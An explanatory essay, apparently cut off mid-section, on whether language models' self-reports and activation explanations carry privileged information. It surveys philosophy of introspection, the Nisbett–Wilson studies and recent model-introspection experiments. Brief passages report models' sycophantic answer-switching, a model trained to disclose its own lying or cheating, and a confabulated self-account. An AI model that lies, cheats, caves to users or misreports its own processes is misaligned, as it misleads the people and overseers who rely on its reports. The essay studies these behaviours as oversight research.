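# Privileged access in AI self-report and explanation: does an explanation reveal the model or only its input?

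## What does privileged access mean, in people and in AI models?

Privileged access is a way of learning about a mind or a machine from the inside that outside observers do not have. Philosophers have long used the term for people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings, and researchers now also use it when studying large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can produce fluent explanations of their own answers, and other models can produce fluent descriptions of what goes on inside them. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it contains anything that an attentive outsider could not have guessed.

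*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses an example about a person named Alice to illustrate the difficulty. One language model, the target, processes a text about her. A second, the explainer, must state which country the target associates with Alice. Suppose the explainer answers "France".

The answer may have come from the prompt, the text the target received. If the prompt mentions that Alice grew up in Lyon, anybody who reads it can answer. The answer may also have come from the explainer's own knowledge, since the explainer is a language model too and may have learned facts about Alice, or about people with similar names, in training. Or it may have come from the target's activations, the numbers the target computes between reading its input and producing its output. We learn something about the target only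 if the answer came from the activations.

These sources would often all give the same answer. If Alice is famous and French, a correct answer doesn't show where the explainer found it, so an experimenter needs a case in which the sources would give different answers. Li and colleagues built such cases by inventing people, with home countries and favourite foods, and teaching the invented facts only to the target model. Unless it guessed, an explainer that names the right country for an invented person must have found it in the activations.

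### Some vocabulary

A language model takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time. It calculates each piece in successive layers, using two kinds of numbers called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next and store what the model has learned, including Alice's country. The model computes new activations for each input, so a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations until a prompt brings it up. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their target model on biographies of, and interviews with, the people they had invented.

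Nobody can read activations by eye, so researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one thing. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues trained probes on the activations that a model computes for sentences labeled positive or negative. Given the activations for a new sentence, such a probe returns the probability that the sentence is positive. Probes make mistakes, and each detects only what it was trained to detect. The paper's probes, which also covered ethics and truth, averaged 73.1% accuracy on test sentences. An explainer that answers any question in ordinary words looks much more useful, but it is also much harder to check, because its answers may be based on something other than the activations.

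That is why researchers distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, a usage for which Li and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the model's behaviour, while a plausible one convinces the reader. For example, readers might accept an explainer's claim that the target placed Alice in France because of her surname, when the target had responded to the name of a cheese two lines earlier. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, since the true cause of a behaviour is sometimes one that nobody would believe.

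### What philosophers have meant by it

The argument about privileged access in people is much older than the one about machines, and Li and colleagues cite the philosopher William Alston for the word "privileged". Aoki and colleagues give hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without studying your own behaviour, but other people have to rely on your expression, what you tell them or some measurement.

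This inward way of finding out is usually called introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process must meet at least three conditions to count as introspection: it yields judgements about a mind, only about one's own mind, and about what is going on there now or was a moment ago. The restriction to one's own mind matters most here. A man who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror is not introspecting, because anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, take effort, or detect a state that already existed.

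People who speak of privileged access tend to conflate three claims about self-knowledge. The first is that it is infallible, so a person who believes she is in pain cannot be wrong. The second is that it is more reliable than other people's knowledge of her. The third is that she gets it in a different way than other people do. Infallible self-knowledge would also be reliable, but a person can have a separate way of knowing without being more reliable, or be more reliable without having a separate way of knowing. In the first case, a man feels his own tiredness but misjudges it every evening, while his wife, who can't feel it, judges it better from his yawning. In the second, a man knows that he sulks after losing at cards because he has watched himself do it for forty years. He will predict his moods better than a stranger would because he has more observations, but he uses the same method.

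Hardly anyone supposes that a language model is infallible about itself, so the interesting claim is that it has a privileged route to knowledge about itself, meaning one that some other observer lacks. Testing this claim requires first specifying the observer.

In *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971), Alston distinguished many more than three versions. He began from a familiar analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something when she believes it, her belief is justified, and it is true. Stronger and weaker versions of privileged access differ in which of these three conditions guarantees which other. On every version, nobody else is in the same position to know her mental states.

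| Alston's term | If the person… | …then necessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility | believes she is in a mental state | her belief is true and she has justification for it |
| Omniscience | is in the state | she knows that she is |
| Indubitability | believes she is in the state | nobody can have grounds for doubting that she knows it |
| Incorrigibility | believes she is in the state | nobody else can show that she is mistaken |
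| Self-warrant | believes she is in the state | she has justification, though the belief may be false |
| Truth-sufficiency | is in the state | she would have justification for believing it, though she may not believe it |

The first four look too strong, at least for beliefs and desires. Alston describes an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter at home because she fears a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says she only wants to protect the girl. She has a desire she does not know about and claims a motive she does not have (or not to the extent she supposes), and other people may be able to show this. The four are harder to refute for sensations. Even so, Alston noted that recognising a sensation as pain means applying a general concept to a particular instance, and people can misapply concepts.

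Alston thought self-warrant was the most defensible of the six. It allows that a person can be wrong about her own mind, and even that someone else can prove her wrong, but it still gives her belief a standing that an observer's belief does not automatically have. He thought even this version could be challenged. One can imagine a world in which people's reports of their feelings are no better a guide to what happens next than their reports of the furniture around them. In that world, their beliefs about their feelings would sometimes lack justification. So the guarantee may rest on our standards for judging beliefs, on those standards combined with psychological law, or only on what usually happens. Alston arrived at 34 versions of the thesis by varying the kind of guarantee.

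Alston's paper describes the separate route as "direct" knowledge, which he read in two ways. On the causal reading, a mental state gives rise to the belief about it with no steps in between. Alston set this aside because nobody knew enough about how such beliefs arise to say what steps there were. He preferred a reading based on justification, in which direct knowledge doesn't rest on other knowledge. If he learns from the *Ann Arbor News* about a fire at the corner of Huron and 5th, his belief rests on knowing that the paper reported the fire and that it is reliable about local events. His belief that he feels disturbed seems to rest on no other knowledge. The causal reading may work better for language models than it did for people, because researchers who have a model's weights can record every number the model computes between the question and the reply, though interpreting those numbers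 is a separate problem.

Alston argued that Bruce Aune, one of the critics of privileged access in his day, had refuted infallibility and then supposed that only ordinary empirical reliability remained, when several positions lay in between. It would be as easy to make this mistake about a language model by concluding from one false statement about itself that it has no inside information. The false statement shows that the model is fallible about itself, but the model could still be generally more reliable on that subject than others are, and it could still have a separate way of knowing about itself.

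### The stockings and the observers

The best-known argument against the separate route came from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, when people explain why they did something, they mostly work out a plausible reason.

One of their studies took place in a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey. Passers-by, 52 in all, looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, picked the pair of the best quality and explained the choice. The four pairs were identical. Position made a large difference all the same: people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played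 a part, usually with a worried glance at the person asking. (The researchers had not planned this. They had been trying, without success, to influence choices of garment through smell.)

The stocking study shows that people can miss a real cause, but not where their wrong reasons come from. To investigate that, Nisbett and Wilson turned to outsiders. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to nudge later answers. For example, "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the nudges doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Observers who had only heard a description of the study judged how likely each pair was to have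 an effect. Their judgements correlated positively with the students' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

The most elaborate comparison was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then stated how each factor had affected each rating. A group of observers, who saw no file, answered questions such as how someone's good looks would affect how much they liked that person.

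Readers and observers gave nearly the same answers. The correlation between the two groups' average answers was .89 for liking, .84 for sympathy, .99 for intelligence and .77 for flexibility. On intelligence, the readers' reports were also accurate, correlating .94 with the factors' true effects. The reports of the observers, who had read nothing, correlated .98. The readers were much less accurate on the other judgements, with correlations of −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility, and the observers were about as inaccurate.

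From this Nisbett and Wilson drew a criterion that has outlasted much of the rest of their paper. Psychologists had counted a correct report as a sign of awareness, but Nisbett and Wilson asked for a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who know the situation only in outline. If outsiders do equally well, the subject's report may be true, but it gives no reason to believe in an inner source. For example, a stockbroker might correctly state how much weight he gives to a company's earnings. Before crediting him with insight into his own judgement, one should check whether his textbook, or his guess about another broker, would have predicted the weights equally well.

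A match with observers shows that the readers could have given their answers without introspecting, but not that they did. In the intelligence ratings both groups were right, which is also what one would expect if the readers had introspected and the observers had guessed well. The other ratings are stronger evidence against introspection, because both groups went wrong in the same way. They probably shared a method, and the observers cannot have been introspecting about a file they never saw. Each of these correlations rests on group averages for only five factors, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

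### Replies

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about the causes of their behavior. Some shoppers, they acknowledged, may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and some may have been right that another feature mattered more to them. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people's knowledge of causes, but they accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans better than observers do. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not say they believe in complete parity between self-knowledge and knowledge of others. It describes the evidence for parity as contentious.

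Ericsson and Simon gave the most developed early reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They accepted that the subjects in these studies had done no better than observers, but attributed this to the questions the subjects were asked. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and they can report it well if they speak during the task or immediately after it. If they are asked about something they never attended to, or are asked too late, they have to infer an answer as an observer would.

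Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the studies invited people to infer an answer rather than remember one. When an experimenter tells a man that he took more electric shock than average and asks him why, the experimenter isn't clearly asking him to remember anything. Comparisons between groups pose a bigger problem. For example, the true effect of the spilled coffee is the difference between the average rating from women who read about the coffee and the average from women who did not. No reader made that comparison, so none could have retrieved it from memory.

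Ericsson and Simon also had evidence that reports can match behaviour closely when the question fits what people remember. In card-sorting experiments by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. This consistency doesn't show that they had an advantage over an observer, who might have worked out the same rule from the same cards.

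The reply works better against some experiments than others. Delay cannot explain the stocking result, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as the shopper had announced her choice. On Ericsson and Simon's model, the shoppers may never have attended to position and so had nothing to remember, but this explanation comes close to granting the original point about that kind of cause. The remaining dispute is narrower than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both sides agree that people can report the contents of attention and the intermediate results of their thinking. They disagree about whether people ever remember the process itself or only reconstruct it.

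Some of these obstacles are smaller with a language model. An experimenter can give the same target model the file with and without the coffee, and the first reading does not influence the second, so the experimenter can measure the coffee's true effect on that model. But choosing the observer is harder. Nisbett and Bellows gave their observers a one-line description of each factor. An observer of a language model may be another language model that has similar training and sees the full prompt and the target's answer. A self-report that is more accurate than an observer given one-line descriptions may add nothing to what this better-informed observer can work out.

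## What must an explanation add beyond inputs and outputs?

An explanation counts as evidence about a language model only if it contains something an outsider could not have worked out without it. Researchers mostly agree on that, but they disagree about what the outsider can use, which ranges from a single prompt to the model's entire training data, and one definition involves no outsider. The same report can therefore count as introspection in one paper and as ordinary inference in another.

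### Five definitions and a thermometer

The definition that doesn't involve an outside observer is also the easiest to satisfy. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They called this definition "lightweight" because it does not require self-knowledge to be immediate or privileged. It follows philosophers who think people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's.

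Even this definition excludes some reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing, and they concluded that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work. They accepted a report about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each piece of text. A model has no direct access to this setting. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "HIGH". The setting had affected the answer through the sentence, which gave them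 the causal link they required.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, shows her the thermometer when she wakes up, and asks whether she has a fever. She reads it and answers correctly. Her body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused her answer, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection. Intuitively it isn't, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

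Song and colleagues define introspection as a system learning about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. The woman fails this test, since a bystander can do as well with the same effort. Gemini also fails, since a third party could prompt it for a sentence and judge the temperature from that. When Song and colleagues ran the comparison, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. A model would pass if it could read its temperature from an internal configuration that an outsider could reach only with a probe that takes much more computation.

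Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. They noted that anyone could hand one model's conversation to another model, which would continue as if it had taken part, and they partly guarded against this by asking for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. They also suggested that the reasoning could take place in a hidden monologue. Neither step does much to answer the thermometer example, because an outsider can still prompt the model for a sentence and reason about it in the same way. Their definition may well suit their purpose, which was to find out what "introspection" could mean for a machine. But anyone who hopes to learn from a model what an external evaluator could not find out needs the stricter definition.

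Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, chose a different rival. On their definition, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and receives the same question, does not. Their examples show what this rules out:

- "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails because many models could work it out.
- "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails even when it is true, because the statement is likely to be in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.
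- "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" depends on the model's history. If its training included many corrections of such sums, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. If not, the report could be introspective.

The woman with the thermometer is a harder case for this definition. If the thermometer is part of the question, a second person with the same education would also see it and give the same answer, so the woman isn't introspecting. But if the question is only "Do you have a fever?", the second person can't tell, and the woman meets the definition. Language models raise the same problem. Gemini wrote its elephant sentence after receiving the question, so another model that receives only the question doesn't see that sentence.

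Li and colleagues, who devised the Alice example, define privileged information rather than introspection. They call information about a model privileged when someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, which means using the model from outside, for example by prompting it. On this definition, the woman's fever could be privileged information if conversation alone would not have revealed it. But she has no privileged access to it, because she learned of it from an instrument that anyone could read. The definition fits what Li and colleagues were testing, since a verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, is an instrument like the thermometer. It fits self-reports less well, because someone who can prompt a model freely can ask it about itself, and whatever it reports correctly is then available by prompting.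 To apply the definition to a self-report, an experimenter has to keep the report from the observer.

Aoki and colleagues give the most explicit version, which they call strict privileged access. It has two conditions: an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it. The woman fails the first condition because the thermometer reading was part of her input.

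| Definition | What the outsider has | Does the woman's report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | There is no outsider | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | The same question, the target's training data and greater ability | Only if the thermometer is not part of the question |
| Song and colleagues | Any method that needs no more computation | No |
| Li and colleagues | Black-box use of the target | The fever may be privileged information, but she has no privileged access to it |
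| Aoki and colleagues | The input and output texts | No |

The definitions also differ in how capable the outsider may be. Suppose a small model reports something about itself correctly, and only a far larger model can match it. The small model meets Song and colleagues' definition because the larger model needs more computation, but it fails Binder and colleagues' because a stronger model can match its report.

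Another approach is to judge how the model arrives at its report, without comparing the model with anyone else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a report to be accurate, to change if the internal state changes, and to depend on that state internally rather than through text the model has already produced. A further requirement concerns whether the model represents its own state as such, which is separate from privilege. The woman who reads her temperature from a thermometer fails the requirement of internal dependence, because her temperature affects her report through something outside her. Lindsey considers Binder and colleagues' definition too weak, since it doesn't exclude what a model infers from its own outputs, and finds Song and colleagues' more compelling.

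Judging introspection by route and judging it by comparison can still give different results. Suppose a model reads one of its internal states directly, and an engineer then invents a probe that reads the same state equally well and needs little compute. The probe changes nothing under Lindsey's criteria, but under Song and colleagues' the model stops introspecting, even though it is the same model. That sounds odd as a claim about the model's nature but sensible as a claim about the value of its reports, because nobody needs to rely on them once the probe is available.

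### The observer's resources

A model's input and weights together determine its activations, so anyone who has both, and unlimited computing power, can recalculate every activation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves a related result about BERT, an early language model. BERT's internal representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because processing can rearrange the information in the sentence but cannot add to it.

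The weights, by contrast, store facts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the home countries of the people Li and colleagues invented. An observer with only the prompt lacks these facts, but one who also has the weights lacks nothing in principle. A claim of privileged access is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which observers lack that access.

Researchers who study AI audits sort outsiders in a similar way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where auditors can only query a system and see its outputs, from white-box access to its weights and activations. They add "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers trained and deployed the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks these kinds of access by how close they bring the auditor to rebuilding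 the system from scratch.

A useful ranking of explanations has five levels, and a made-up case shows how they differ. A model must choose between two washing machines, A and B. Machine A is cheaper and quieter. The model chooses A and reports that it based its choice on price alone.

An observer with only the input can predict that the model will choose A, but not why. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses this observer, and takes privileged access to mean that a report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides. An observer with both the input and the output, like Aoki and colleagues', learns that the model did choose A, but that choice fits a preference for low prices and a preference for quiet equally well. A correct report of the rule behind the choice is therefore privileged relative to both observers.

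An observer with a record of many past choices may not need the report. If the model once turned down a quiet, expensive machine for a noisy, cheap one, the record already shows that price matters more to it. Binder and colleagues used roughly this observer. They could not give M2 all of M1's training data, so they trained it on examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that this would serve about as well. An observer who can query the model doesn't need the record to contain a revealing case, because she can offer the model the same choice herself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, defines privileged access relative to this kind of observer, as access to internal variables that "external behavioural analysis alone" cannot reliably recover. The observer at the top of the ranking has the weights, so she can run the model, record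 its activations and change them to see what happens.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned a model to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters, including Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price, but the training examples showed only which product the character would choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers.

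An observer can infer very little about five weights from a single choice, since many combinations would have led to the same purchase. An accurate list of the weights would give that observer a lot of new information. But Atkinson and colleagues also gave the model many choices and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the weights that best explained them. By a late stage of training, these estimates correlated 0.92 with the weights built into the model, and the weights the model reported correlated 0.83 with the estimates. An observer with that many choices could have used the same regression to estimate the weights without the model's report.

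The researchers needed the regression to find out whether the report was right. In any experiment of this kind, the experimenter must have another way of knowing the answer in order to check the report. The report can therefore be privileged only relative to an observer who is given less information than the experimenter has.

Small differences in what the observer has can matter a great deal. Many developers let users see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers as well as the answer itself, which puts those users somewhere between a reader of outputs and a holder of the weights. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It did in half the cases. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers told an observer nothing about what it had registered.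 A probe trained on its activations nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. (AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Most of the information missing from the model's answers could be recovered from its scores for "YES" and "NO", without probing its activations. The gap between the two scores gave an AUC of 0.887. The model favoured "YES" less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, but the difference was never large enough to change its answer. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage over these scores shrank to 0.008.

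The observer's ability matters as well as its evidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or cheated at a task. It reached a mean AUC of 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same examples reached only 0.684 and 0.647, and the paper treats this gap as evidence of privileged access. But a more capable outside model without that training reached 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, which reduces the advantage over the best outside model from about 0.22 to 0.08. Training the observers on the same data is a fair way to test whether the data explains the model's success, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the best observers available.

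### Measuring what an explanation adds

Information theory offers a way to put the comparison into numbers. Let R be the internal process that produced the answer, O the evidence the observer already has, and E the explanation. The entropy H(R | O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the observer is about R given that evidence. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The explanation adds the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

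I(E; R | O) = H(R | O) − H(R | O, E)

The information an explanation adds is the conditional mutual information between the explanation and the model's internal process, given what the observer has already seen. If the observer has seen the prompt and the answer, an explanation composed from those two texts alone adds zero information about the process, however convincing it sounds.

In the washing-machine case, suppose the model follows one of two rules, "choose the cheaper" or "choose the quieter", and the observer considers them equally likely. Machine A is both cheaper and quieter, so seeing the model choose it leaves the observer with 1 bit of uncertainty about the rule. The table gives the value of several kinds of report.

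| The model's report | How often it is right | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the rule at work | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always says "price" | 50% | 0 bits |
| Is right three times in four under either rule | 75% | about 0.19 bits |
| Is always right under the price rule and right half the time under the noise rule | 75% | about 0.31 bits |
| Always names the wrong rule | 0% | 1 bit |

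The stock answer "price" is right half the time, but it adds no information because the observer expected to hear it whichever rule was in use. A report that is right three times in four leaves the observer with odds of three to one. The remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂(4), or about 0.81 bits, so the report has added only about 0.19 bits. A report with symmetric errors has to be right about 89% of the time to add even half a bit.

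A report with the same 75% accuracy can be more informative if all its mistakes occur under one rule. If the model's answers are always right under the price rule, then an answer of "noise" shows that noise was the rule.

Mutual information measures whether a report varies with the internal process, not whether the report is correct, so accuracy needs a separate check. For example, the reports of the model that always names the wrong rule are all false, but they still carry a full bit, because an observer who knows this can reverse each one and learn which rule the model used.

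Accuracy alone is just as poor a guide. Suppose 90% of models trained in this way go by price, and the observer knows this. Giving "price" as the explanation every time would be right for 90% of the models but add nothing to what the observer knows. Even a perfect report could add only about 0.47 bits, because the observer was already fairly sure.

Moving up the ranking of observers changes O and therefore the result. Once the observer has seen the model choose between a cheap, noisy machine and a quiet, expensive one, H(R | O) falls to zero, and so does the 1 bit that a perfect report added. On average, more evidence can only lower H(R | O), which is the most an explanation can add. But it can occasionally make a particular explanation more valuable. For example, a model might describe its rule in a code, and only the better-informed observer might have the key.

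A positive result means that the explainer had some source of information beyond O, but it doesn't show that the source was the activations. If the training data included the sentence "you always choose the cheaper machine", the model could repeat it and score a full bit against an observer who had not read that data. Lindsey gives a similar example of an ungrounded report, in which a model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. Binder and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving the observer the training data, which makes that data part of O.

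### Observers with limited computing power

The formula assumes an observer who draws every conclusion the evidence supports, which no real observer does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. According to standard information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are close to useless to everyone else.

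Xu and colleagues replaced the ideal observer with one limited to a family of prediction methods, V. The uncertainty Hᵥ(R | O) is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V achieves when it predicts R from O. The usable information in a piece of evidence is how much it lowers that error. If V contains every possible method, this becomes the ordinary measure of information. If V is smaller, calculation can create usable information, which is impossible in the standard theory. For example, decrypting a message lets an ordinary reader learn its contents, although it adds nothing for the ideal observer.

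This matters most for observers who have the weights. A company that has trained a model can in principle recalculate everything the model does, so by the ordinary measure no explanation could give it any information. In practice, its engineers cannot make sense of billions of numbers by reading them. An explanation that correctly names the rule behind a decision could save them months of work and give them close to the full bit of usable information.

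The change also allows explanations that the ordinary measure excludes. A good summary of a 300-page contract contains only information from the contract, but it is useful to someone with ten minutes to read. Similarly, an explainer that only restates what it can infer from the prompt may add usable information for a weak observer without using the target's activations. A test of privileged access therefore needs an observer who is good at interpreting the prompt.

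Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to cases where the observer already has something to go on, which is the version that explanations require:

Iᵥ(E → R | O) = Hᵥ(R | O) − Hᵥ(R | O, E)

They also showed how to estimate such a quantity by training one predictor on the baseline evidence alone and another on the baseline evidence plus the new material, then subtracting one score from the other. Their baseline was a word's identity, and their new material was a language model's representation of that word in its sentence. For explanations, the baseline would be the prompt and answer, and the new material would be the explanation.

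Training one predictor on the explanation alone and comparing it with another trained on the prompt and answer can understate what the explanation adds. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation that contains a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such cases are fairly rare, so the representation alone predicts part of speech worse than the word alone does, even though it supplies the information the word lacks. When they tested ELMo, another early language model, this kind of comparison credited its upper layer with 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech, while the conditional method credited it with 0.20. An explanation that mentions only the one surprising feature of a decision would be undervalued in the same way if an experimenter scored it alone.

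The experimenter still has to choose V, and a weak choice can make almost anything look privileged. Song and colleagues in effect limit V to methods that use no more computation than the self-report itself. But an observer who has the weights could run an exact copy of the model, ask it the same question and get the same report with the same amount of computation. If that counts as a third party's method, no model could introspect. Their condition that the third party has no special knowledge of the situation presumably excludes copying, and reasonably so, because running a copy relies on the model's access to itself and doesn't show that anyone could do without that access.

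In Villuri and colleagues' study, how much information the activations appear to contain beyond the text depends on the observer used for comparison. The probe on their small model's activations reached an AUC of 0.964. Among methods that had only the text of the logic problems, a measure of word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642. But a probe on a different language model, which had processed the same 1,200 problems, reached 0.990. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a fact about the text, so a more capable system could find it there without access to the small model.

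## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

Predictions about behaviour are the easiest self-reports to check. An experimenter asks a model how it would respond to a prompt, then gives it the prompt in a separate conversation and compares the prediction with the response. It is harder to establish that the prediction relied on information an outsider lacked. Binder and colleagues tested this by having a second model predict the first model's responses, and most later work either builds on their test or disputes it.

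### Llama against GPT-4o

A typical question in the test presents the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks what the second character of the model's continuation would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the model's next number in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether its advice to a business would favour making money.

The questions concern a property of the response because a model could give the response itself without knowing anything about itself, just by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and answering the prompt. The models also had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise a model could have written "Fuji" and then read off the second letter.

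Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then recorded each model's real responses and fine-tuned it on 30,000 questions about them, with the correct answers. The test covered the same properties but used new material, so a model trained on the second characters of its Wikipedia completions now had to predict the second characters of animal names. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

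That improvement doesn't show privileged access, because the examples may have taught GPT-4o patterns in its behaviour that another model could also have learned from them. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and called the result M1. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour and called the result M2. On new material, M1 predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while M2 predicted them with 31.8%.

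With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. If one model were simply better at this kind of prediction, it would have been more accurate in both comparisons. More training did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But not every model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. For GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

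Binder and colleagues found further evidence in how well calibrated the models' predictions were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated predictor would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, not its probability or the alternatives. Even so, on a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Cross-prediction training, on another model's behaviour, cut it only to 21.3.

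The last experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had already been trained to predict its own behaviour, on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. For example, the model might now give a different answer when asked for the next country in a list. This training contained no hypothetical questions, so it did not teach the model to revise its predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

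### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggested that the models were simulating themselves. On this account, the model's earlier layers work out that it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and its later layers extract the second letter, "u". The model processes the prompt much as it normally would and then takes this extra step, so it needs no stored facts about itself.

Self-simulation would explain why the predictions followed the change in behaviour, since retraining the model also retrains the simulation. It would also explain the calibration if the model simulates a range of likely responses, not only the top one. But Binder and colleagues offered self-simulation as speculation and did not look for "Fuji" in Llama's activations.

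The models' failures are also consistent with this explanation. They could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of a response. Each part of a review depends on the parts before it, so a model probably cannot work through the whole review within the calculation that produces a one-word prediction.

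Self-prediction also gave no advantage on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so both had learned something about when Llama gives in.

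Singh and colleagues count self-simulation as privileged access because an observer cannot recover the simulated response from the prompt. They add that it does not require the model to represent its own processing, since the letter comes from the simulated word. Self-simulation also has limited practical use because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged, anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a sentence can ask it to complete the sentence.

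### The objection from similarity

The test may have been too easy for M1 because Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model probably predicts another model better the more the two have in common, so a near-copy of Llama might have predicted M1's behaviour as well as M1 did, without any access to M1's internal states.

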